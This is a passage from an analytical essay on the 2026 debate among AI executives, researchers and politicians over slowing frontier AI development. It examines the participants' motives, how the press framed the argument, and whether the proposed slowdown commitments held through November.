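Huang's more specific charge is that companies asking for a slowdown want relief from the laws they already face. This is partly right, because Amodei did want an exemption from competition law, but it doesn't hold for liability. In November Amodei wrote that new rules shouldn't excuse companies from civil claims, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Other sceptics suspect that the companies want an excuse to spend less on a race that none of them can win. An agreed slowdown could save them money whether or not the danger is real.

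Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile piece on a partisan blog, points out that Anthropic had just gone public at a value of about $1.5 trillion. It claims that Amodei's outside auditors would all come from organisations that Anthropic, its investors or its friends directly control. It is hard to see how that could be true of the government agencies that Amodei also wants to do the testing. But people in AI safety often have ties to one another. Christiano, for example, wrote an influential 2016 paper with Amodei, as Chivers mentions, and used to work at OpenAI. Agreement between the two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between strangers.

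Self-interest could explain the dissent at least as well. Nvidia's revenue reached $96.2 billion in its latest reported quarter, and a slowdown could reduce demand for its chips. Trump wants the United States to win a race and has risked a good deal of political support on it. Hinton's position is the hardest to explain this way, because he doesn't run an AI company and left a job at one to speak out.

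### Did the news pick out the alarmed?

Journalists described the same weekend very differently. Berkowitz described rivals setting aside years of feuds, and *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported "unusual common ground" among Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis. The Indian Express reported a "deep divide" between people who want governments to police AI and people who think that would crush competition. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would think the argument was nearly over.

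Headlines also dropped conditions. Christiano wrote that most people could die if developers built superintelligence without more robust alignment and then permanently lost control of it. Mint's headline was that he had warned AI could "kill" most people. Chivers' headline was more careful in one respect, describing AI pioneers as having "reaffirmed" a warning. Hinton had been saying the same thing for three years when he repeated it in September, and it made news only because more people were listening.

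News outlets covered the sceptics too. CBS News, *Fortune* and Axios all reported on Huang, and *Fortune* interviewed LeCun at length. Amodei and Altman also published their own words, so reporters didn't invent the change in the labs' position. News coverage can explain why the alarm seemed so sudden and widespread, but not why Amodei, who had called slowing down untenable in January, wanted to do it in September.

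Choosing people because they are famous has a similar effect. Eight of the twelve rows in the table are for people who signed the pause letter, the extinction statement or both, or who have worried about AI for years. A quarter of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less in December 2024, and LeCun is almost the only famous scientist in the table who represents their view.

### Did the agreement last through November?

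In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei maintained that AI must slow down and proposed five principles for a law. His company, Anthropic, had also delayed its next training run and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Diario TI notes, however, that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and proposes no values for the thresholds at which regulators would step in.

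OpenAI shelved a model in September and still seems to favor pacing AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace".

Google's conduct is harder to reconcile with a slowdown. It kept releasing frontier models that autumn, even though, according to Freedom Bunker, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Hassabis had praised a direction without committing Google to a particular pace, so he hadn't broken a promise, and Musk's three-word comment committed xAI to even less.

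The sceptics didn't change their minds either. LeCun repeated his views in October, and in November the US government still regarded a lead over China as its best protection.

People who want to slow AI development have begun to disagree more openly about how much to slow it. Amodei still rejects a pause. Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security and oversight to stop later, when stopping matters most. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown,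 Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).
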